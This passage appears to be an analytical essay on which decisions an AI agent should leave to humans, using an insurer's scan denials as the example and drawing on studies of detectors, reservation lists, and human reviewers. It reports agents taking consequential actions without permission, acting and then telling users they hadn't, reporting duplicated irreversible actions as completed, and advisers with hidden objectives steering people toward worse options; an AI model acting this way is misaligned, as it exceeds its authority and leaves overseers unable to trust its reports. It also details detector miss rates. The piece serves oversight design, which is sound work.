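R is the action's severity, and α is a threshold that never falls as R rises. An action counts as authorized only if it fits the task, rests on admissible evidence, follows a permitted method, and is within the agent's authority. The earlier threshold also rose with the stakes, but p was only the probability that denying the scan was right, while Armesto and Kolb's probability also accounts for whether the agent was allowed to deny it.

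An agent with a reservation list therefore still relies on a confidence threshold, but for whether an action is reserved rather than whether it is right. If a review costs $20 and letting a reserved decision slip through counts as a $2,000 loss, the agent should hand over any action with more than a 1% chance of being reserved (20/2,000). Someone who thinks a doctor must make every reserved decision, whatever the review costs, would reject the $2,000 figure. But even an absolute rule needs a threshold in practice, because few actions have exactly zero chance of being reserved, and an agent that accepted no risk would send nearly everything to doctors.

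The change can still be a large improvement. It is usually much easier to tell whether an action refuses care than whether the care was necessary, and the first question has a checkable answer even when careful doctors would disagree on the second.

### The arithmetic of detection

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of which are reserved for humans. A detector that catches 95% of the reserved actions and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 will miss 5 reserved actions and flag 198 unreserved ones. People will receive 293 actions, only 95 of which are reserved.

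Most of the flags are false alarms because unreserved actions are far more common. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were reserved, the same detector would still send people about 209 actions, and fewer than one in 20 of those would be reserved. As reserved decisions become rarer, a larger share of the cases reviewers see is irrelevant, and reviewers become more likely to approve actions without scrutinizing them.

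Real detectors face the same trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that checks the company's coding agent for actions that are dangerous and go beyond what the user authorized. A fast filter examines each action that isn't on a list of safe ones, and a slower check with written reasoning reexamines whatever the filter flags. The table applies the error rates that Anthropic and Yan measured to the same 10,000 actions.

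| Detector | Reserved actions missed | Actions flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above (misses 5%, wrongly flags 2%) | 5 | 293 | 32% |
| Anthropic, fast filter only (6.6%, 8.5%) | 7 | 935 | 10% |
| Anthropic, both stages (17%, 0.4%) | 17 | 123 | 68% |
| Yan (14%, 4%) | 14 | 482 | 18% |
| Yan, also flagging low-confidence labels (11%, 7%) | 11 | 782 | 11% |

Anthropic's second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The miss rate comes from only 52 real actions, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Yan's rates come from 120 tools, chosen partly because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, so an ordinary set would probably give better results. Flagging low-confidence labels helped only a little, because the model made most of its mistakes with high confidence.

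Anthropic has since reported better figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Researchers showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers refused it 143 times, and the detector blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects.

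People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the detector missed, so adding a human check behind this detector would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. If people's mistakes had been independent of the detector's, they would have caught about 16.

### How well agents recognize what isn't theirs to decide

Agents can follow a written list well. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave three models written policies that determined whether they could act or had to ask. Their balanced accuracy, which weights the two kinds of case equally, was 97% to 100%, and all six mistakes were unnecessary questions. In 17 decisions adapted from a retail customer service test, the models never attempted an unauthorized action. The cases were short and synthetic, and each had an answer that followed from the rule, but the results are still good evidence for giving agents an explicit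 list.

Agents do much worse when they have to infer the limits, and they usually have to, because users rarely list what is off limits (*Overeager Coding Agents*, 2026). Pochampally also tested ten models on 156 scenarios without stated limits, asking whether they would take a proposed action, ask permission, request a missing fact, or refuse. In scenarios where most of the human annotators would not have acted, the models chose to act 20% to 59% of the time. The annotators were three computer science students who often disagreed, so some of those cases are debatable. When the instruction no longer asked for the proposed action, every model became far less willing to take it, and the models' willingness fell more than the annotators' did.

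Models were also less cautious when they did the work themselves. Pochampally gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks to complete with tools, and all ten models asked the user less often than they had when judging. One Gemini model chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. The cause is unclear because the tasks differed from the judgments in several ways, including that the model had to come up with the action itself. An insurer shouldn't assume that an agent that correctly describes its limits in an interview will observe them at work.

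Irreversibility is a common entry on reservation lists, but the evidence on whether models respond to it is mixed. In Pochampally's judgments, the share of cases in which models would act fell by 17 to 63 percentage points when the action was made irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no such caution in tasks that agents carried out. It tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, with one version safe to complete and the other containing a reason to stop, such as conflicting instructions. When they should have stopped, the models declined 63% of the tasks that would change something and 62% of those that only asked for information. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

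When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models canceled the flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the tasks where they should have stopped, agents acted and then told the user they hadn't. A record based on agents' own reports would count those cases as successes.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on tasks where a tool failed and left it unclear whether the action had gone through. Agents were no more careful about repeating an irreversible action, such as sending an email, than a reversible one. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

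Danger is often easier to detect than a lack of permission. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its earlier test, the detector correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history. Whether an action is reserved can depend on who approved what, which can't be determined from the action alone.

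Reddit users complain more often about AI agents overstepping than about agents asking needlessly. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, classified 6,623 failures that people described there. Agents worked outside the task in 7.5% of them, took consequential actions without asking in 4.2%, and asked needlessly in 1.2%. These figures don't show how common the failures are, since people post about what annoys or alarms them. In a follow-up survey, the researchers found no correlation between how often Reddit users reported a failure and how many participants had experienced it.

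An insurer can avoid much of the recognition problem by giving its agent no tool that issues denials. The agent could then only approve a request or refer it to a person, so no software would have to detect denials. This works for decisions that correspond to a single tool or database entry, but less well for a broad category such as "decisions with serious effects on a patient". It also doesn't prevent the failures below, which can occur even if the software recognizes every reserved action.

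### Entries that cover too much or too little

Drafting an entry requires choosing which differences between actions matter, and a poor choice makes the entry too narrow or too broad. "Deleting records" leaves out overwriting them, which can destroy the same information. "Irreversible actions", as in Singapore's framework, covers every email an agent sends. If the insurer's entry covers 1,000 of its agent's 10,000 actions when only 100 need a doctor, even a system that perfectly detects the covered actions will send doctors 900 cases that don't need them.

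Experts don't always agree on what an entry covers. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tools into five classes, from those whose actions change nothing to those whose actions nobody can undo. An action counts as fully reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own draft labels for 481 tools with labels derived from the tools' built-in descriptions. The labels differed for 118 tools, and for 61 of those, the difference determined whether a person had to approve the action. The labels from the built-in descriptions were more lenient for 20 of the 61 and stricter for 41.

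Neither set of labels is a reliable standard. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with an AI system's help, he kept 75 and raised 67. Some changes reflected different assumptions about who could undo an action or who might have seen it. Two insurers that both reserve "irreversible actions" could therefore have quite different lists.

People who write their own lists may also avoid committing themselves. Yan asked 35 people without software backgrounds to set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting something, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "never" for only 16. Each participant then supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions in a day, 7 of which went beyond its task.

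Participants who used written rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for people who approved each action themselves and 54% for those who had an AI system screen the actions. Of the unwanted actions that went ahead under the written rules, 90% did so because the participant approved them when asked. Yan recruited some participants specifically for the written-rules group, so assignment wasn't fully random, and the agent was fictional. Still, the result shows that a list made up mostly of "ask" rules leaves nearly all decisions to be made when the agent asks.

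### Permitted steps that add up to a reserved decision

A list usually applies to one action at a time, but a series of permitted actions can have the effect of a reserved one. Suppose the insurer's agent may request missing documents, close incomplete cases, and set deadlines for resubmission. It asks a physician for a physiotherapy report, closes the case after five days without an answer, and asks for newer records when the physician applies again. The patient never gets the scan, even though the agent did not issue a denial, which is the action reserved for humans.

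A reservation list that relies on a threshold can fail when a decision is split into parts that each fall below it. Cash reporting rules have the same weakness. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split a transaction for the purpose of avoiding the report. An agent may split a decision without intending to avoid review, simply because it breaks every task into small steps, so a rule against deliberate evasion would miss many cases.

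Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, notes that ordinary authorization software evaluates each request without reference to earlier ones. The remedy is to write rules that cover sequences of requests. In Armesto and Kolb's example, a company may allow someone to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment.

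Waghmare and Sufi used recordings of earlier agent runs to test a rule based on the order of an agent's actions. Once an agent has read any data, the rule requires approval before it sends anything to a destination that isn't on an approved list. In 29 of the runs, the researchers could identify an action that carried out an attacker's instructions. The rule would have stopped all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes something. It would have required only slightly more approvals in the 1,209 harmless runs, 1,904 compared with 1,895. However, it stopped the 11 additional actions only because it treated visiting a web page as a possible way to send data out. Replaying recorded runs also can't show what the agents would have done after being stopped.

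The order of the steps also matters, because an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later (*Designing for Doubt*, 2026). An agent that cancels a patient's appointment before asking a doctor about the scan leaves the doctor with fewer options, even if canceling appointments isn't on the list. The insurer's most useful safeguard against splitting is probably to define some entries by their result. "Any request that ends without approval" would cover the closed case and the expired deadline as well as the formal denial.

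### The choice made upstream

A reserved decision can also be made, in effect, before it reaches a person. The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and how it had assessed her. It told her the score and outlined how scoring works, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

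The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. The Court of Justice also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the customer could then question only the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

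The same reasoning applies to an insurer whose agent scores each request for medical necessity before a doctor decides. If the doctors deny nearly every request with a low score, the agent may effectively be making the decision, even though a doctor signs the letter. The court set no percentage of agreement at which reliance becomes strong, and a high percentage wouldn't prove strong reliance, since careful doctors would also agree with an accurate agent most of the time. To test for reliance, the insurer could have doctors decide a sample of requests without seeing the scores and check whether their decisions change.

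An agent can influence a decision before it reaches the doctor even without producing a score. An agent that writes the summary chooses which symptoms the doctor reads about, and an agent that assigns cases chooses which doctor reads them. A list that reserves only the final selection for humans would leave both choices to the agent. Requiring the doctor to make the whole decision avoids this but saves the doctor much less time.

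### When waiting decides

Human review takes time. In the earlier example, people received 293 cases, but only 95 should have gone to them. At five minutes each, those 95 cases take about 8 hours to review, and all 293 take more than 24. An insurer that hired only enough doctors to review the 95 would fall about 16 hours further behind with every 10,000 actions.

Designers have chosen different rules for what happens if nobody answers:

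- In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent can ask a question that has a default answer, which takes effect if the person doesn't reply in time. In one example, a customer with two orders has mentioned canceling only one.
- Anthropic's coding agent normally turns to the user after its detector has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running where it can't ask anyone, the process ends.
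- Arora and colleagues' hospital agent transfers the case to the clinician on call when a time limit passes.

When a user doesn't respond to a question reserved for humans, the system can apply a default answer, end the process, or ask someone else. Only asking someone else still leaves the decision to a human. A default answer decides the question, even if it takes effect only because the user was at lunch. Ending the process also decides it if the task was urgent, because the task won't be done in time.

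The default for unanswered requests also affects how hard the organization tries to answer them. If requests lapse, the insurer saves money by having too few doctors. If they count as approved after three days, understaffing loses it money, so it has a reason to hire more. Germany's deemed approvals for permits work this way. The same approach would suit most scans but would be dangerous for a decision such as releasing a patient from intensive care.

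### Emergencies too fast for people

Sometimes a person can't make a reserved decision in time. On July 1, 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude above Überlingen, Germany. An air traffic controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend. Seconds later, the airliner's collision avoidance system instructed them to climb. The crew followed the controller's instruction. The other aircraft, a cargo plane, descended as its own system instructed, and the two collided, killing all 71 people on board both aircraft.

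The controller was working alone that night and didn't know what the onboard systems had advised. He had the authority to give the order, but he had almost no time and less information than those systems. International rules later made clear that pilots should follow the collision avoidance system when its advice conflicts with a controller's instructions.

People still decided what to do in such emergencies, but they did so in advance and for a whole class of cases. That works for emergencies that designers can foresee and test. Another approach is to let the agent delay the harm until a person can decide. In one of Armesto and Kolb's examples, a security agent may disconnect a computer it thinks an intruder has taken over, but it may not delete the computer's data. If the agent was wrong, someone can reconnect the computer an hour later.

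A temporary measure can itself cause harm. For example, disconnecting a hospital's computer might delay treatment. Some emergencies have no harmless first step. For those, whoever writes the list must choose between a hurried human decision and an automatic one, and should state that choice in the list, because otherwise the agent's default will determine what happens.

### The US list of work closed to contractors

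The US government has run the longest test of a written reservation list, with people rather than AI agents. It buys much of its work from private contractors but reserves "inherently governmental functions" for its own employees. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines these as functions "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform them.

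That definition is too vague to settle many cases, so officials added examples. The White House's procurement policy office published a list in 1992, and the government's purchasing regulation later adopted about 20 entries. They include commanding military forces, conducting criminal investigations, setting foreign policy, hiring federal employees, awarding contracts and, more surprisingly, drafting testimony to Congress. The government began rewriting the whole purchasing regulation in 2025, but the definition in the 1998 act doesn't depend on that regulation.

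In 2011 the procurement office issued a policy letter with two tests for work that isn't on the list. The first reserves functions that by their nature exercise the government's sovereign powers. The second reserves work in which the use of discretion commits the government to one course of action when others are available and existing policy doesn't already limit the choice. A contractor may develop options, or make choices within limits that officials have set, if an official can override the result. Germany's rule on automated decisions makes a similar distinction.

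The letter also warns that a contractor's work can be so extensive, or so close to a finished government product, that it preempts the official's decision. It therefore lists a second set of functions "closely associated" with the reserved ones, such as preparing budgets, developing regulations and evaluating bids. Agencies may give this work to contractors but must supervise it more closely.

Auditors found that supervision was the weak point. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 117 work descriptions for contracts at the Department of Homeland Security. More than half called for services that closely supported inherently governmental functions. Officials generally acknowledged this but had not assessed the risk that contractors' judgment was shaping government decisions. The finding did not prove that contractors had made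 particular decisions.

GAO reported in 2008 that contractors made up 42% of the specialists who prepared contracts at one Army contracting center, and that they did the same work as the government employees. Only a government contracting officer could sign the contracts. The center could therefore comply with the rule on awarding contracts while people outside the government did much of the work that determined what the officer signed.

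Agencies relied on contractors partly because they had too few employees. An understaffed agency has a reason to read its list of reserved decisions narrowly, as does a company racing a competitor. An insurer with too few doctors would have the same reason, and its agent would also be cheaper than any contractor and could prepare every case.

The contractor list suggests that an insurer should list both its reserved decisions and the work closest to them. For denials, that work would include summarizing records, scoring medical necessity and closing incomplete requests. The agent could still do this work, but the insurer would have to check regularly how much the agent's work influenced the doctors. GAO could find the problem at Homeland Security because contracts describe what each contractor is supposed to do. An insurer's auditors would need an equivalent record of what the agent did before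 each case reached a doctor. The software around the agent should produce that record, because agents' reports of their own actions are sometimes false.

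## What people add when the decision is theirs

The Army officers had a power that no contractor could use, but they signed contracts that other people had prepared and may have decided very little. The insurer's doctor could end up in the same position. Sending every denial to a doctor works only if the doctor forms an independent view, and if the aim is to prevent mistakes, that view must also be accurate. The evidence on independence is discouraging, and the evidence on accuracy is mixed.

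### Formal and real authority

A person can have the right to make a decision without having effective control over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), a standard account in economics, calls the right formal authority and the control real authority.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several possible projects. Each puts effort into investigating the projects and learns either everything about them or nothing. The boss picks the project she likes best if she has learned everything, but otherwise she accepts whatever the subordinate recommends, because some of the other projects would be disastrous and she can't tell which. The subordinate then has real authority but no formal authority. Aghion and Tirole call the boss's acceptance rubber-stamping and treat it as a sensible response to ignorance.

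Let E be the probability that the boss becomes informed and e the probability that the subordinate does. B is what the boss gains from her favorite project, and α is the share of B that she gets on average from the subordinate's favorite. Her expected gain is:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her own investigation

A small increase in E is therefore worth (1 − eα) × B per unit to the boss. If the subordinate is always informed and α is 0.8, the boss gains 20% of B by becoming informed. If α is 0.99, she gains 1%. The better the subordinate's proposals are for her, the less she gains by checking them.

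In the model, α measures how closely the two people's interests agree. An agent's mistakes lower the value of its proposals much as conflicting interests do, so as the insurer's agent makes fewer mistakes, the insurer's doctors have less reason to read the files. Real authority passes to the agent, although nobody chose to transfer it and the reservation list hasn't changed.

Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both shift real control from the person with formal authority to the subordinate. They observe that company directors who wait for the finished annual report usually have to accept it, because by then they have no time to investigate. A doctor who first sees a request when the agent's draft denial arrives is in the same position.

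### Experts and a coin flip

In the 2026 Anthropic paper *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured how much real authority experts keep when they work with an agent. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a program or treatment. Each used a coding agent to analyze data for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end an advisory program for farmers.

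The task required four analytical decisions and a final recommendation, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* that one decision was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favor, and participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly, leave the data alone, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

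On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favored 86% of the time. Since a coin flip determined which option the agent favored, participants who ignored the agent would have matched it 50% of the time.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been chance (p = 0.069). But the agent's leanings on the four earlier analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues present this second result as exploratory, but it fits the worry that someone can make the last decision freely after the agent has settled the ones that lead to it.

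Participants remembered most of their decisions correctly, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and 15% mentioned the agent. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence.

These results don't show that participants made mistakes, because both options were defensible and someone with no strong preference may reasonably accept a competent colleague's view. The study was small, the client was fictional, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But the 72-percentage-point difference between agents that favored opposite options is far too large to be due to chance.

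The result is most troubling for decisions without a right answer, where an agent's accuracy does least to weaken the case for having a human decide. The decisions the agent settled here were of that kind. An insurer's board that asks an agent to compare two coverage policies could adopt the agent's priorities and sincerely believe they were the board's own.

In other experiments, people followed bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a trial by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options in financial and emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Advisers with a hidden objective to promote a worse option moved preferences toward it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and at least three-quarters of participants in each group still called their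 adviser helpful.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, people chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favored one race, people followed them in up to about 90% of cases. This suggests that managers may fail to correct a biased system even if they show little bias when deciding on their own.

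People also can't reliably report whether their own judgment is independent. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers showed real estate agents listings with altered prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed students, but unlike the students, who admitted it, the agents mostly denied being influenced. An insurer therefore can't ask its doctors whether they judge independently and rely on the answer.

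### Why reviewers stop looking

Participants in these experiments worked for about an hour, whereas a doctor who reviews denials does it every day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that doing the work makes people worse at it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves operators with only the rare, difficult interventions, which they no longer have the practice to handle.

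Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and some of their evidence is developers' complaints that supervising coding agents is dull. Stronger evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI that highlights possible growths in some of their colonoscopies. In the months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. In the months after, they did so in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The study wasn't randomized, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop.

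Rare mistakes are harder to catch, even for a reviewer whose skills are intact. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known cancers into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and later showed the same images in a test where half of the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their ordinary work and 12% in the test. If the insurer's agent is right about 99.9% of its denials, a doctor who reviews 100 a day will see a wrongful one about every ten days.

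This weakens the argument that a second check on every denial pays for itself when a wrongful denial does great harm. In the earlier example, a $30 review guarded against an expected loss of $100, but that assumed the doctor would catch nearly every mistake. The review pays for itself only if the doctor catches more than about 30% of them, and Anthropic's paid testers caught 14% of the dangerous commands they saw.

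Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that can arise because developers often train systems on users' approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the system will learn to write smoothly. An insurer that retrained its agent on drafts its doctors had signed could get denials that read better but are no more correct.

Governments have nevertheless written human review into many rules. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some forbid decisions made only by machine, some stress that officials may depart from the machine's advice, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green finds that people can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems. He proposes that agencies show evidence that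 a proposed form of human oversight works before they use the algorithm, and then submit that evidence to public review.

The first flaw Green identifies concerns how people perform under typical conditions, and an agency can partly change those conditions. In *Green*, Hindi (2025) quotes him telling the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. This time pressure may cause some of their failures.

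### Denials signed in bulk

Some US health insurers have been sued over claim reviews that were allegedly too quick to count as reviews. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the insurer Cigna that flagged claims whose diagnosis didn't match a list of approved tests and treatments. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents the reporters obtained, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

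Patients sued Cigna in California, alleging that it owed them an individual review by a doctor and had denied their claims without one. Cigna replied that the system was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it covered common, low-cost procedures and ran after patients had received the care. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of the legal claims and allowed others to proceed.

A second case concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long older patients will need care after leaving the hospital. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in 2023, families alleged that UnitedHealth used the estimates to override treating doctors and that 90% of the denials were wrong. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it is weak evidence about denials that were never appealed. UnitedHealth said that the software only informed its staff and did not make coverage decisions.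 In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. The contract documents described coverage decisions as the work of clinical staff and physicians.

Neither ruling found that any doctor had failed to review a claim. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Journalists reported the 1.2-second figure based on company documents, and the 90% figure is an allegation. The courts would have to establish how much the doctors actually influenced the denials.

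The two cases also involve different failures. The Cigna doctors allegedly had formal authority over the denials but no time to use it. The news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers set targets for keeping patients' stays within 1% of the software's estimate. Staff with such a target may read every file carefully and still have little freedom to disagree with the software.

### Blame without control

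Signing off on a decision has legal and moral consequences even when the signer had no influence over it. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The person in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone.

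Prosecutors concluded in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal accident investigators also blamed her inattention, but they criticized Uber for failing to supervise its operators or guard against the complacency that such work produces. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

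Vasquez could have braked if she had been watching. An insurer's doctor who has one second to review each claim, or a quota for agreeing with the system, has less control than she did, yet the doctor's name is on the letter and their license may be at stake. Green warns that oversight rules can shift accountability from the agencies and vendors who choose a system to the junior staff who operate it. The managers who set the caseload may even find this useful, because it gives them someone else to blame.

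The insurer can make the doctor's responsibility fair by giving the doctor the time, records and freedom to disagree. If it won't, it should put a manager's name on the denials. Mitchell and colleagues would also bar people from reviewing output if they benefit from its approval, which would rule out bonuses tied to denials.

### Whether people improve the result

If the doctor does judge independently, whether the decisions get better depends on how the doctor compares with the agent and how well the doctor uses the agent's advice.

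The broadest evidence comes from an older review. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were mostly in tasks that required a decision, rather than in writing or other creative work.

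If that pattern holds for today's systems, letting doctors overrule an agent known to be more accurate will, on average, add mistakes.

Randomized trials in medicine show how much the value of advice depends on how people use it. Goh and colleagues gave doctors difficult written cases, with or without access to the language model GPT-4. In their 2024 trial on diagnosis, the 50 doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In their 2025 trial, 92 doctors decided how to treat patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as the model alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

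Neither trial found that doctors with the model did better than the model alone. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models are much stronger, so it is probably harder now for a doctor to improve on the model's accuracy in written cases like these.

Results from courts are mixed. The main risk in releasing a defendant before trial is that they won't return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City cases and simulated its release decisions. It would have cut missed court dates by up to 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 42% with no more missed dates.

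*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and they seemed to make better use of information it lacked and to overreact less to dramatic events. Some people's discretion therefore adds value, and an employer could identify those people by keeping records of their decisions.

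A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. A judge received a risk score in some cases and not in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) reports that the score didn't make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the score alone would have made them less accurate. A language model also did worse than the judge. The Wisconsin score is a simple points system based on nine facts about the defendant, which may be why it did worse than the algorithm in New York. A claim that an agent is more accurate than people needs evidence from that agent on that task.

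In the largest hiring trial, AI conducted some of the interviews, but human recruiters made every hiring decision. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Applicants whom the AI had interviewed received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still employed after a month. The AI agents apparently drew out information that helped the recruiters. This is a favorable example of AI influencing a human decision through an earlier step, but it doesn't show whether the recruiters added anything to what the AI could have decided.

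In Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment, the agent made people's analyses more accurate but also took over choices that had no right answer. According to 凤凰网, 55% of the analyses people did without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI.

Expertise seems to help, though not reliably. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) observed 20 professionals using an agent on a data science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts were more willing to leave some of the test unfinished so they could break the task into parts and check the agent's output. But The Transmitter also cites a study of 50 mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when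 they used computer-aided detection.

A reviewer can use a second agent to identify which cases deserve attention. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions and could revise their answers after seeing suggestions from two AI agents. Teams that switched to an answer both agents gave were usually right, but teams more often failed to adopt a correct suggestion when the agents disagreed. People may therefore benefit least from the agents' suggestions in the cases that most need human judgment.

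### What the scores leave out

All of these results depend on what the researchers counted as a good decision, and for many decisions nobody sees what the alternative would have led to. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, using the fact that some judges release many more defendants than others. Denials create the same difficulty, because a patient who never gets a scan has no image that could prove the denial wrong.

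A score may also measure only one of the decision-maker's aims. A judge who releases a mother of young children, knowing she is somewhat more likely to miss a hearing, may be weighing the children's welfare rather than misjudging the risk. Similarly, the GPT-4 trials scored doctors' written answers against an expert rubric, and no patient's health depended on the result. The Swedish mammography trial is stronger evidence partly because it followed real women for two years.

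Average scores also don't show whether the mistakes are scattered or concentrated in one group of patients. Short trials can't detect the loss of skill that the Polish study suggests, and that loss would lower the human baseline after a few years.

The largest omission in these trials is that they don't address arguments unrelated to error for reserving decisions for humans. None of the trials measured whether defendants or patients received reasons from someone who had considered their case, or whether they cared about this. If patients are owed a human decision, a trial in which the agent makes fewer mistakes shows how many extra mistakes result from giving them one, but it can't show that this is too many.

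### Keeping the judgment independent

The most natural remedy is for the doctor to decide before seeing the agent's proposal. In an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. As a group, the three designs reduced the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most.

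Deciding before seeing an AI's view protects people less than it appears to. Among Herdağdelen and colleagues' participants, those who had already taken a side when the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if it disagreed with them than if it agreed. Sabour and colleagues' participants had also rated their options beforehand. In a trial by Everett and colleagues (2025) with 70 clinicians, the order made little difference to accuracy. Clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%.

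The first judgment is still useful because it leaves a record the insurer could act on. If the doctor, unaided, judges the scan necessary, the insurer could approve it or send the case to a second doctor before the first can be talked out of that judgment.

Even when the draft is hidden, the doctor knows the agent would deny a request if the agent refers only those requests and approves the rest alone. To conceal this, the insurer has to mix in requests that the agent would approve. If those make up half of the files, the doctor can't infer the agent's recommendation from the referral, but has twice as many files to review. A smaller share adds less work but makes the recommendation easier to guess. The insurer can also use the extra files to check the quality of the agent's approvals.

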